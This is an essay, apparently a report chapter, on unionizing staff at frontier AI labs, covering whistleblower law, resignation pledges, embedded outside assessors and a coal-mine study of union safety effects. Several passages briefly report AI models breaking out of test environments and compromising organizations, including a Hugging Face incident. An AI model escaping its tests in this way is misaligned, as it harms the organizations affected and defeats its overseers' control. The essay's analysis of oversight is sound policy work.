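Cautious staff may gather at the labs they trust most, as the last section noted, which could leave a union much weaker at careless labs, where a strike would do the most good. Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab each have 1,000 employees, and 300 at each would stop work over a serious safety problem. If 200 of those 300 move from the careless lab to the careful one, the industry still has 600 such employees, but their share rises from 30% to 42% at the careful lab (500 of 1,200) and falls to 12.5% at the careless one (100 of 800).

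Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. *OpenAI Exodus* listed seven safety staff who had left within about six months in 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, signed the July 2026 letter as an Anthropic employee, and Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. Anthropic also recruits people who care about safety, so departures from OpenAI explain only part of the gap.

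Moving to a careful lab doesn't always resolve an employee's safety concerns either. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. According to Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but felt locked in a race.

Organizing could speed up this sorting if managers came to see cautious applicants as future strikers. American labour law prohibits refusing to hire someone for supporting a union, but a lab can reject a candidate who thinks development should slow down, and the candidate would struggle to prove that the union was the real reason. Labs could also retaliate against safety researchers as a group, and there is some precedent for this. JS Tan told Blanc that technology companies cut their AI ethics teams partly to "reset the balance of power" with employees whose politics they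 blamed for unrest.

One reply is that cautious people leave because they can't change anything, so a union that gave them some power would encourage them to stay. Excellent researchers are also scarce, and a lab that turned away everyone with doubts about AI would lose some of them. One researcher wrote on LessWrong that they had joined OpenAI already committed to refusing harmful work, including work to make models more capable, and had been able to keep that commitment. The researcher credited a relaxed manager, an existing reputation in the field and a company culture that was different then, none of which an unknown applicant in 2026 could count on.

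### Restricting the supply of labour

Some LessWrong commenters oppose unions in principle, whatever their members believe about AI. One compared a union to companies that agree to fix prices and tentatively thought governments should ban both. The economic argument concerns what Freeman and Medoff described as the monopoly face of unions. When a union pushes wages up, employers hire fewer people and customers pay more, so some worthwhile work never gets done. Frontier researchers also hardly seem to need help with their pay when, as Lovely notes, some can command packages worth billions of dollars.

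Another commenter answered that if everyone fishes freely in a lake, they may empty it, so an agreement to catch less can leave them all better off. The objector accepted that harm to others is an exception but wanted the government to deal with it, for instance by taxing fish. A third person recommended *Governing the Commons*, by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, which describes how communities have managed shared resources through their own rules, such as taking turns at the best fishing spots.

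The exception matters a lot for AI, because releasing a dangerous model harms people who have no part in the transaction. But higher wages are a bad way to prevent this. Suppose one project would earn a lab $20 million and is harmless, while another would earn it $100 million and do $150 million of expected harm to outsiders. A pay rise that added $30 million to the cost of each would stop the harmless project but leave the dangerous one profitable, whereas a tax equal to the expected harm would stop only the dangerous one.

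If staff could tell which project was dangerous, their refusal to work on it would have the same effect as the tax. The objection therefore applies strongly to a union that mainly raises pay, but much less to one that mainly refuses particular work. A real union would probably do some of both.

### When AI does the research

A strike threatens a company only while the company needs the strikers. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a LessWrong essay from early 2026, argues that staff have leverage only while labs want far more skilled people than they can find. It suggests that safety researchers may be scarce for only another 12 to 18 months, and that once the labs go public, they will answer more to shareholders than to researchers. Anthropic went public within that time. The labour organizers in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) think AI has already weakened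 technology workers in general.

AI is certainly speeding up the labs' own work. According to the July letter, the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". One observer, whose comment Zvi collected, was shocked by how much AI agents had accelerated the best alignment researchers they knew. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, plausible within two years. But none of this evidence shows how much a lab could get done if its researchers walked out, which determines the researchers' leverage.

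In the last section's example, a safety fix cost the lab $100 million and a walkout would have cost it $500 million, so management would act if the chance of a walkout was above 20%. If AI agents could keep enough work going to cut the cost of a walkout to $200 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%. If they cut it below $100 million, management would rather accept a certain walkout than pay for the fix.

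Employees' leverage needn't fall in proportion to the share of work that AI does. If AI handles 80% of the tasks in building a model but can't do the rest, the lab still needs people to finish it. A strike might then need fewer participants, though the company would also have fewer people to buy off. Steinhorn's interviews suggest that DeepMind's researchers were still hard to replace in December 2026.

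Readers of *AI safety has 12 months left* disagreed about whether safety researchers had any leverage to lose. One argued that labs fund safety work only to please the star researchers who make models more capable. On this view, the leverage belongs to those star researchers and would disappear only when AI could replace them, by which time it would be too late to matter. Another reader called the claim that safety researchers have no leverage "really, really false". If the first reader is right, a union of safety staff alone would have almost no power, and organizers would have to recruit the people building the most capable models.

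DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the answer to automation is to unionize now, before companies can say that researchers are replaceable too. But a first union contract in the United States often takes more than a year to negotiate, and employees could lose much of their leverage in that time. Even a contract won early would usually expire within a few years, and employees would then have to negotiate a new one with much less leverage.

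## The case for relying on other channels

Lab researchers might lose their leverage before a union can negotiate a first contract, but employees can already raise safety problems in other ways. Since January 2026, California has protected some lab staff who report grave dangers, and that autumn Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Most of these channels also avoid the median-member problem, since one worried employee can call a regulator even if all their colleagues disagree.

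### California's whistleblower law

California's SB 53 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers, or use a contract to prevent the report. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who came across a fault while building a product might not.

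Covered employees can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or union representatives.

The danger must be a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Two whistleblower lawyers, Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, argue in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that this threshold is far too high and leaves out harms such as biased hiring and damage to children's mental health.

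SB 53 is a little broader than that criticism suggests, because it also protects people who report breaches of its own rules. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for testing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow it. An employee who learns that the company skipped a promised test can report that without showing that 50 people might die. Employees outside the covered group can report such breaches too, under an older California law. This helps less if the framework's promises are vague, since vague promises are hard to break, so organized staff could usefully press for precise ones.

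The law does less to get a problem fixed. Companies above the revenue threshold must run an anonymous internal channel, give whoever files a report monthly updates on their response, and share reports and responses with directors and officers every quarter. This resembles the dated list of concerns a staff organization might keep. But a company could truthfully write "no action" every month, and only the person who filed the report receives those updates. Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the framework, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, compared with the $100 million cost of fixing a problem in the earlier example.

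Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sex discrimination against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns. The executive denies the discrimination, and an outsider can't easily tell who is right.

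SB 53 makes such cases easier to win when it applies. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A just cause clause goes further in one respect, because the employee doesn't have to connect the dismissal to a report.

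Ronickher and Rothberg also object that SB 53, unlike other California whistleblower laws, does not explicitly let employees recover their financial losses. Those losses can be large at a lab. The lone employee in the earlier example expected a benefit worth $10,000 from reporting a problem. If dismissal would cost them $4.7 million in unvested stock, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of dismissal is below about 0.2%. No law is likely to deter retaliation that well, so employees with valuable stock need compensation if they are dismissed for reporting.

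Nobody yet has good figures on how many people use the law. The attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of employees' reports every year from January 2027.

### Federal and European rules

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps.

| | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors |
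| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53's own rules | "Substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security; breaches of federal rules; security lapses that could let someone steal the technology |
| What a successful employee can get | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal fees |

The second row matters most for AI, because many of the dangers that worry lab staff are not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who warned the government that an OpenAI model might break out of a test, as happened in the Hugging Face case. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. The proposed act probably would, if the employee could reasonably call the danger specific. The act would have made little difference in the actual case, because fear of punishment played no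 known part in it.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee. A Senate amendment becomes law only if the full Senate adopts it and it survives negotiations with the House.

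Congress could also weaken existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. Depending on the final wording, employees could lose California's protection and get either a better federal one or nothing in its place.

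The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as current employees, and the employer normally has three months to tell them what it has done about the report. It also protects people who help a whistleblower, which can include a union representative. But the report has to concern a breach, a weakness the American bill tries to avoid. The directive doesn't apply to the Google DeepMind organizers, who work in Britain under a separate whistleblowing law.

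All these laws would be more useful to employees who had an organization's support. Someone who has just seen an alarming test result probably doesn't know whether they count as a covered employee, or whether the result shows a "specific" danger. Pro bono lawyers can tell them, and so could a union. A union could also find colleagues willing to testify, and notice if several people who used the internal channel later lost their jobs.

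### Six people who spoke up

The best collection of AI cases comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which reviewed more than 70 cases and published accounts of six people who spoke under their own names. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and AIWI found some change there in every case.

Some of the changes were large. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking questions inside Google about Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, then resigned and campaigned against it, and Google dropped the project. Others were modest. After Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualized pictures, the company updated some safety features but kept the product on the market. Google created a responsible AI unit after blocking a paper by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and pushing her out, but it is not clear that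 the unit addressed what she had complained about.

The personal consequences were often severe. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but still can't find work. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's wealth, by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. But three of the six founded organizations that now work to hold AI companies accountable, and one still works for the company they criticized.

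All six cases AIWI published were successes, but AIWI chose which cases to publish. They show that one determined person can sometimes change a large company, but not how often. If none of the other cases it reviewed had led to any change, the success rate would be below 9%. The selection could also make internal channels look worse than they are, since a problem that a manager quietly fixes never becomes a public whistleblowing case.

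Not all six succeeded alone. Gebru's dismissal led to an inquiry from Congress and an open letter with 7,000 signatures. If the letter contributed to Google's response, the case supports collective action as much as individual whistleblowing.

More people now choose to stay anonymous. AIWI found 16 further cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders went to journalists anonymously. One group revealed that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. But anonymity is becoming harder to keep. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, email and documents, and used it to identify employees who had access to leaked information. A staff organization would face the same risk, and would be unwise to keep its membership list on company systems.

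### Waiting for a second witness

Matching systems share the risk of reporting by holding back a confidential report until enough other people have filed the same one. Callisto does this for sexual assault, and the nonprofit Psst offers technology workers an encrypted store for their concerns that can work similarly. A charity or law firm can run such a system without employers' agreement.

The chance of a match depends heavily on how many employees know about a fault. Suppose each employee who knows has a 30% chance of filing a report, and the system releases reports only when two match. If five employees know, the chance of a match is 47%. If only two know, it falls to 9%, and if only one knows, the report is never released. Only a few specialists may have seen some of the most worrying AI results.

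Reports of AI faults are also harder to match than reports of assault. A system can match assault reports by the attacker's name, but two engineers might describe the same fault in entirely different words, one as a gap in monitoring and the other as odd behavior by a model. The system could match on something broader, such as the name of the model, but it would then group people with unrelated complaints. A human reader could sort out the complaints if the employees trusted that person with technical secrets, but SB 53 doesn't list matching services among the places where employees can safely take those secrets.

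Organized staff could make matching work much better by getting more people to use it. If encouragement from colleagues raised each of the five witnesses' chance of filing from 30% to 60%, the chance of a match would rise from 47% to 91%.

### Promising to resign together

The LessWrong post about unionizing safety staff ended up proposing resignation pledges instead of a union. Employees would all sign the same pledge to quit if their company crossed stated red lines. A third party would keep the names confidential but tell the company how many people had signed, and might also judge whether the company had crossed a line. The plan would not require a recognized union or a majority of the workforce.

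The pledge is meant to solve a problem with individual red lines. An employee might tell a manager on joining that they will quit if the company starts racing. If it does, one person's departure won't stop it, but if the employee stays, the manager has less reason to believe the next threat.

A joint pledge still puts pressure on a company only if the company believes people will keep it. Suppose 100 employees pledge to quit if their lab crosses a red line, each departure would cost the lab $2 million, and respecting the line would cost it $100 million. A lab that cared only about money would respect the line only if it expected more than half of them to leave. Each employee who quit would give up unvested stock, perhaps worth millions of dollars, and could instead stay and hope that enough of the others left.

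The red lines would also be hard to write. If they describe only a disaster, resignations will come too late to matter, and nobody will believe that people would give up a fortune over minor failures. Whatever the wording, the company's best response is to look for a way around it. Appointing a third party to decide only moves this problem to someone else.

Resignation also works only once. Strikers can go back to work when management gives in, and strike again if it breaks its word, but people who have resigned can't check whether the company kept its promise. The pledge seems more useful as a supplement to a staff organization than as a substitute for one. Representatives could negotiate over a possible breach first, and members would resign only if that failed. Even if nobody ever resigned, the number of signatures would give outsiders some indication of how much the lab's staff care about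 safety.

### Quitting in public

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 showed how many people one departing employee can reach. His posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his stock there would have vested, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That made his warning more credible, because he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company, though he still owned OpenAI stock.

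LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that three senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely because of the resignation. The sources were anonymous and the bill was still under negotiation, but few internal complaints could have had such an effect.

Still, people who quit can't count on this much attention. Another Anthropic safety researcher had resigned in February and caused only a minor stir (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). By September, AI models at both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments, and the public was more willing to listen. The blogger paddo counted 169 million views for Coxon's thread within days, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Leike had been much more senior than Coxon, so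 the difference is probably due more to timing than to who was speaking.

Coxon was also warning about where the industry was heading, rather than reporting a specific fault that Anthropic could fix. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan under which the company would keep building, according to paddo.

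Evan Hubinger, one of Coxon's most effective supporters, was still Anthropic's alignment lead when he publicly endorsed the warning. Newton reports that his post drew another 41 million views. Hubinger had said similar things for years. At least at Anthropic, then, a senior researcher could say publicly that AI might kill everyone and keep their job, which weakens the case that people have to leave before they can speak. The company might be less tolerant of a junior employee with a complaint about a specific product.

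### Whether worried staff should stay

In November 2026 a dispute broke out over whether people like Hubinger should work at the labs at all. Scott Alexander, who wants AI employees to unionize, published a post against what he called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of SURA as the view that employees who take the danger seriously should quit, whatever their role and however much better they think their company is than its competitors.

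Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, a good outcome depends partly on the leading companies having people who understand the danger, and a campaign urging those people to quit would drive them out. This fits his support for a union, since a union can't organize people who have already left.

Mowshowitz accepts that a pause is unlikely and that the world should prepare for not getting one, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks people who quit while raising the alarm clearly do some good. He expects moderate versions of the strategy to help on balance even without a pause, though he isn't sure.

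Others questioned whether employees had to choose between quitting and carrying on. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving prefers, a company stops its own work on more capable models, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if rivals don't follow. Employees could campaign for that without leaving. Irving also warns that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, which would be a problem for the agreement described earlier between staff of rival labs.

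In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sides with leaving. He objects to the plan that staying would support, in which the careful companies race to build dangerous AI first and then make it safe. He argues that any group convinced of its own good intentions could justify racing this way, and that its rivals are usually just as convinced of theirs.

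*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the analogies Alexander gave in reply. In one, he says war is evil, but he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace thinks a lab is more like a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. The two analogies differ on whether a careful lab mainly defends people against a danger or adds to it, so neither is much help to someone who is unsure about that.

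People also disagree about a more practical question, whether labs can replace those who leave. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that someone equally talented who cares less about the risk would take the job instead. Halberstadt thinks it is better to take the job, announce red lines in advance, and resign together with colleagues if the lab crosses them. A commenter replied that labs sometimes fail to fill these jobs well. And if good replacements were plentiful, worried people could leave safely and do more at an outside evaluator such as METR.

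Another problem with Halberstadt's position is that if the lab can easily replace its alignment staff, their threat to resign will put little pressure on it, except through publicity.

Staying is clearly better for reporting particular faults, since people who leave lose access to the systems and won't see the next problem. Leaving is better for warning the public about the whole enterprise. But staying helps only if people speak up, and the commenter had the impression that most alignment staff aren't vocal. An organization that made speaking up safer would therefore strengthen Halberstadt's case.

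### Outsiders inside the labs

Labs could also rely less on employees' courage by letting outsiders look for problems. Labs have often called in investigators after something went wrong. Newton mentions, for example, that Anthropic hired METR to examine the incidents in which its models broke out of tests and compromised at least three organizations. Embedded assessors work inside the company all the time, so they might find a fault before it does harm.

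In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

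These assessors have no stock to lose if they find something that delays a release, and they don't need a majority of the staff to agree with them. They can also publish, which an employee under a confidentiality agreement usually can't. On all three counts they look better placed than a union to protect people outside the company.

Outside assessors such as METR work at the company's invitation, which weakens them. A bank can't send its examiners away, but no law obliges a lab to keep its assessors, so those who want to stay have a reason not to be too troublesome. Government pressure might help. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under the White House accord on AI, though that accord is also voluntary. A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 proposes audits for frontier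 developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), and a law of that kind would be harder for a company to abandon than a voluntary agreement.

Assessors also need to know where to look. Anthropic has roughly 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each of the six METR staff. Assessors can read documents and run tests, but an engineer who has watched a monitoring system fail for months can save them weeks of searching. The engineer would take a risk by talking to them, because SB 53 does not list outside assessors among the people to whom staff can safely report. Organized staff could ask the lab to promise in writing not to punish anyone for talking to the assessors, and could object publicly if it sent the assessors away.

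## Coal mines: more injuries on record, fewer deaths

Nobody has yet observed a frontier lab with a recognized union, so many of the numbers in the arguments so far have been invented. American coal mines provide some real ones, because some mines have had unions, others haven't, and all must report injuries to the same federal agency. The reports must cover deaths, which are hard to hide, as well as minor injuries such as sore backs, which a mine can easily leave off the record.

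*Coal Mine Safety* (2013), by Stanford law professor Alison Morantz, compared injuries at union and non-union mines between 1993 and 2010. It found that union mines had fewer deaths and serious injuries than similar non-union mines, but recorded more injuries in total.

### How the comparison worked

Morantz studied only underground bituminous coal mines. Surface mines have different dangers and fewer unions, and none of the underground mines producing other kinds of coal had a union contract. The injury records came from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects American mines, and the union data came from the Department of Energy. The main models cover 2,635 mines, of which 355 had a union for at least part of the period. They treat each mine in each quarter as a separate observation, but for deaths, which are much rarer, Morantz used whole years.

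Union mines differed from non-union mines in ways that could affect safety. On average, they had 193 full-time workers and had been open for 17 years, compared with 58 workers and seven years at non-union mines. An earlier National Research Council study had found that the death rate in mines with 50 or fewer employees was nearly three times the rate in mines with more than 250. Union mines might therefore be safer just because they were bigger.

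To deal with this, Morantz controlled for the size of the mine and of the company behind it, the mine's age, its output per worker, its location, the date, and whether it used longwall mining, in which a machine shears coal from a long face. The models also control for injuries that led to missed work and for safety penalties over the previous year. A union that had already made a mine safer would have reduced both, so controlling for them might understate the union's effect. A second version, covering 1998 to 2010, added confidential data such as the thickness of the coal beds.

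The statistical method was negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are often zero and vary a lot between mines. In simplified form, the model is

*expected injuries = hours worked × union ratio × effect of the controls,*

where the union ratio applies only to union mines. A ratio of 0.75 would mean 25% fewer injuries per hour worked than at a non-union mine that was otherwise similar.

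Morantz ran the model separately for different kinds of injury. With help from Mark Cullen, a Stanford physician, she defined "traumatic" injuries as sudden ones with visible effects and at least moderate severity, such as amputations, fractures, burns and deep cuts. Deaths count as traumatic too. All other injuries, including strains that build up over months, are non-traumatic. A miner can hardly hide a broken arm, and people seldom dispute that it happened at work. A sore back is much easier to keep quiet about and easier for the mine to blame on something else.

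### What Morantz found

The main estimates, which use only public data, compare union mines with otherwise similar non-union mines.

| Type of injury | Estimated difference at union mines | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries | 35% more | about 22% to 50% more |
| All injuries | 15% more | about 5% to 25% more |
| Traumatic injuries | 24% fewer | 14% to 32% fewer |
| Deaths | 65% fewer | 29% to 83% fewer |

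Morantz published the intervals for traumatic injuries and deaths, and the other two follow from the standard errors in the article. Some press reports give slightly different ranges because earlier drafts of the study circulated.

The estimate for traumatic injuries is fairly precise and hardly depends on the choice of model. Morantz tried six versions, with different measures of mine size and with or without the confidential data, and union mines had between 23% and 32% fewer traumatic injuries in all of them. The estimate for deaths is much less precise because the data include 353 deaths in 18 years, only 75 of them at union mines, and a single accident can kill dozens of people, as the explosion at the non-union Upper Big Branch mine did in 2010. Union mines had at least 56% fewer deaths in every version, but two of the three estimates that used the confidential data were significant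 only at the 10% level.

The increase in total injuries is the least robust result. It shrank to 4–6% with the confidential data and was no longer statistically significant. The increase in non-traumatic injuries remained above 25% in every version.

### Separating danger from recording

The number of injuries on record depends both on how many people get hurt and on how many of those injuries someone records:

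*recorded injuries = actual injuries × share recorded.*

Suppose Mine A has 100 minor injuries in a year and records half of them (50), while Mine B has 80 and records three quarters (60). Mine B looks 20% more dangerous, although it had 20% fewer injuries. The lower number of actual injuries is a *safety effect*, and the higher share recorded is a *reporting effect*. Here the reporting effect is larger, so Mine B has more injuries on record.

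The same arithmetic works for Morantz's estimates. If unions reduced non-traumatic injuries by as much as traumatic ones, union mines must have recorded about 1.8 times as large a share of them as non-union mines did to end up with 35% more on record. For example, non-union mines might have recorded 30% and union mines 53%. If unions didn't reduce non-traumatic injuries at all, the share need only have been 1.35 times as large. The data fit either possibility, so the estimates for minor injuries don't show how dangerous the mines were.

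A reporting effect this large is possible only if non-union mines left many injuries off the record. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Completeness of Injury and Illness Reporting* (2016) compared the federal record with miners' compensation claims in Illinois. The federal record included 43% of the acute injuries in those claims, but only 6% of the chronic injuries and illnesses. The shares were lowest at the smallest companies. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of Accuracy and Completeness of Nonfatal Injury and Illness Reporting* (2013) found that MSHA's inspections and audits alone implied under-reporting of only 5% to 9%, but that matching records to compensation claims revealed more.

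Traumatic injuries may be under-reported too, since most of the acute injuries in the Illinois claims were also missing from the record. But this probably means that Morantz's estimate of a 24% reduction is too low. If union mines recorded a 10% larger share of their traumatic injuries than non-union mines did, for instance, the real reduction would be about 30%. Under-reporting could explain the whole reduction only if union mines failed to report a larger share of their serious injuries than non-union mines did, while apparently failing to report a smaller share of their minor ones.

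Mine operators have a motive to keep the injury count low because a high rate can attract inspectors. According to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Has Taken Steps to Detect and Deter Underreporting of Accidents* (2014), some operators disciplined miners who repeatedly reported injuries, tested them for drugs after an injury, or ran incentive programs tied to injury reporting. Some miners saw these policies as reasons not to report injuries. A union that protects miners against unfair discipline would weaken at least one of those reasons.

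Morantz also cites two studies in which union and non-union workers described similar rates of injury, but the union workers were more likely to receive compensation. That is consistent with union workers reporting more of their injuries, though she notes that some unions may encourage exaggerated or fraudulent claims. Some of the additional injuries on record might therefore be spurious, but exaggeration can't explain the lower number of deaths.

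### Counting incidents at an AI lab

Ranking AI labs by their number of reported incidents could mislead in the same way as Mine B's record. If staff at one lab formed an organization that made speaking up safer, the lab's count would probably rise even if its models became no more dangerous. A regulator who punished the lab for the increase would give every other lab a reason to discourage reports, as some mine operators seem to have done. In California's yearly summaries of employees' reports, a low count could mean that little went wrong or that staff didn't trust the law to protect them.

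One remedy is to copy Morantz and count only incidents that are hard to hide. But AI labs have no perfect equivalent of a death in a mine. At first, OpenAI missed even the break-in at Hugging Face. Serious incidents are also rare. With 353 deaths, the interval still ran from 29% to 83%, so a handful of break-ins can't show which lab is safer.

A better remedy would be to measure the share of problems each lab records. Outside assessors could examine a random sample of AI agents' activity, identify the problems themselves, and check how many the lab had already logged. The inspectors who studied American hospitals used a similar method for harm to patients. If assessors found that Lab A had logged half its problems and Lab B three quarters, they could divide the logged counts of 50 and 60 by those shares to get the true totals of 100 and 80. This would work only if the assessors could recognize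 problems that the staff had missed, and problems with AI agents are harder to recognize than physical injuries such as broken arms.

The mix of recorded injuries is cruder evidence that union mines report more fully. Traumatic injuries made up 42% of recorded injuries at non-union mines but only 30% at union mines, as we would expect if union mines recorded more of their minor injuries. Similarly, a lab that reports an occasional disaster but no small failures is probably not noticing the small ones or not recording them.

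### Why earlier studies found no benefit

Most research on coal mines in the 1970s suggested that unions did not improve safety or made it worse. Morantz describes two dissertations, using data from 1973 to 1975, that found significantly more disabling injuries at union mines. The difference could come from how injuries were reported, because mines kept very poor accident records before 1978.

The National Research Council's 1982 report is harder to dismiss. In its data from 1978 to 1980, union mines recorded more injuries overall, but not more of the kinds that mines were less likely to leave unreported. Union mines also had a lower death rate, but that difference disappeared once the report accounted for mine size. The report suggested that unions had no relationship with safety.

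In 1984 the economists William Appleton and Joe Baker published a study of 213 mines in Kentucky and Virginia, using data from 1978. They found more injuries at union mines, including relatively serious ones. They suggested that the union job-bidding system or lower motivation among union miners might be responsible. In *Unions and coal mine safety*, Bennett and Passmore replied that Appleton and Baker had documented their study poorly, misinterpreted their own analyses and used a badly specified model.

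To check whether her results differed from these because her methods were better, Morantz analysed her own data with a method similar to Appleton and Baker's. The results were broadly like her main ones, so method probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and unions may really have done little for mine safety in the 1970s. Relations between miners and managers were terrible at the time, with 414 strikes at bituminous mines in 1978 alone.

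Unions do seem to have helped earlier in the century. Boal (2018), in *Work intensity and worker safety in early twentieth-century coal mining*, used data on about 500 mines from a time when miners' pay depended on how much coal they loaded. Boal found that working 10% faster raised deaths by about 5%. The union reduced deaths, but not mainly by slowing the work, since it had little effect on the pace.

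Together, the studies suggest that a union's effect on safety depends on what the union does and how well it works with management. A miners' union existed throughout the period, but its members don't seem to have been safer for all of it.

### Large mines and surviving mines

Even in Morantz's data, the benefit appears mainly in large mines. When she divided the observations into four groups by mine size, union mines in the two smallest groups had no clear reduction in traumatic injuries. The reduction was about 18% in the next group and 30% in the largest. She suggests that unions at small mines may struggle to run active safety committees, carry out their own inspections and accompany federal inspectors.

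Some of the 30% reduction may still be due to mine size. Within the largest group, union mines averaged 331 full-time workers and non-union mines 166, and this part of the analysis adjusted only for a mine's size group. In Morantz's main model, that difference in workforce is associated with about 13% fewer traumatic injuries. That would leave a reduction of roughly 20% attributable to the union.

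The benefit also varied over time. Union mines had only 8% fewer traumatic injuries than non-union mines between 1993 and 1998, a difference that could easily be chance, but 33% fewer between 1999 and 2004 and 31% fewer between 2005 and 2010. They recorded 32% more total injuries in the 1990s but about the same number as non-union mines by the end. They still recorded 27% more non-traumatic injuries in the last period, so the gap in reporting had probably narrowed but not closed.

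Closures could have produced some of this apparent improvement. Only 4% of the mines active at the start of 1993 were still active at the end of 2010. The models for 1993 to 1998 include 294 union mines, but those for 2005 to 2010 include only 65. If the most dangerous union mines closed first, the average union mine would have become safer even if no individual mine had improved. Morantz's controls reduce this problem but can't eliminate it, because they don't capture everything that makes a mine dangerous.

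Differences between the mines that unionize and those that don't may also bias Morantz's estimates. Most researchers who have considered this think miners in dangerous mines are more likely to want a union, in which case her estimates understate the benefit of unions. But Morantz also raises the possibility that the companies that spend the least on safety are the best at defeating unions. Non-union mines would then be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to the absence of a union, and her estimates would overstate the benefit. She knew of no research confirming this, but it is plausible.

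As a check, an earlier draft of *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2011) limited the comparison to 1,087 mines, chosen so that the union and non-union groups had similar estimated chances of being unionized. The results were broadly the same but often less statistically significant. Matching can only balance characteristics that the researcher can measure, so it doesn't address the worry that companies that neglect safety may also fight unions.

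A more direct test compares each mine that gained or lost a union with itself, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in danger between mines. Among these 164 mines, having a union was associated with 62% fewer deaths and 38% more non-traumatic injuries, close to the main results. But the reduction in traumatic injuries was only 10% and not statistically significant, and it disappeared when Morantz used the confidential data.

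Morantz puts little weight on this test because more than half of these mines had gone through a major disruption around the same time, such as a change of owner or a halving of production, which could itself have affected safety. Her objection is reasonable, but the best available way of removing permanent differences between mines still doesn't confirm her most precise result. Comparisons of workplaces where a union vote narrowly passed or failed can deal with selection better, though they come from other industries.

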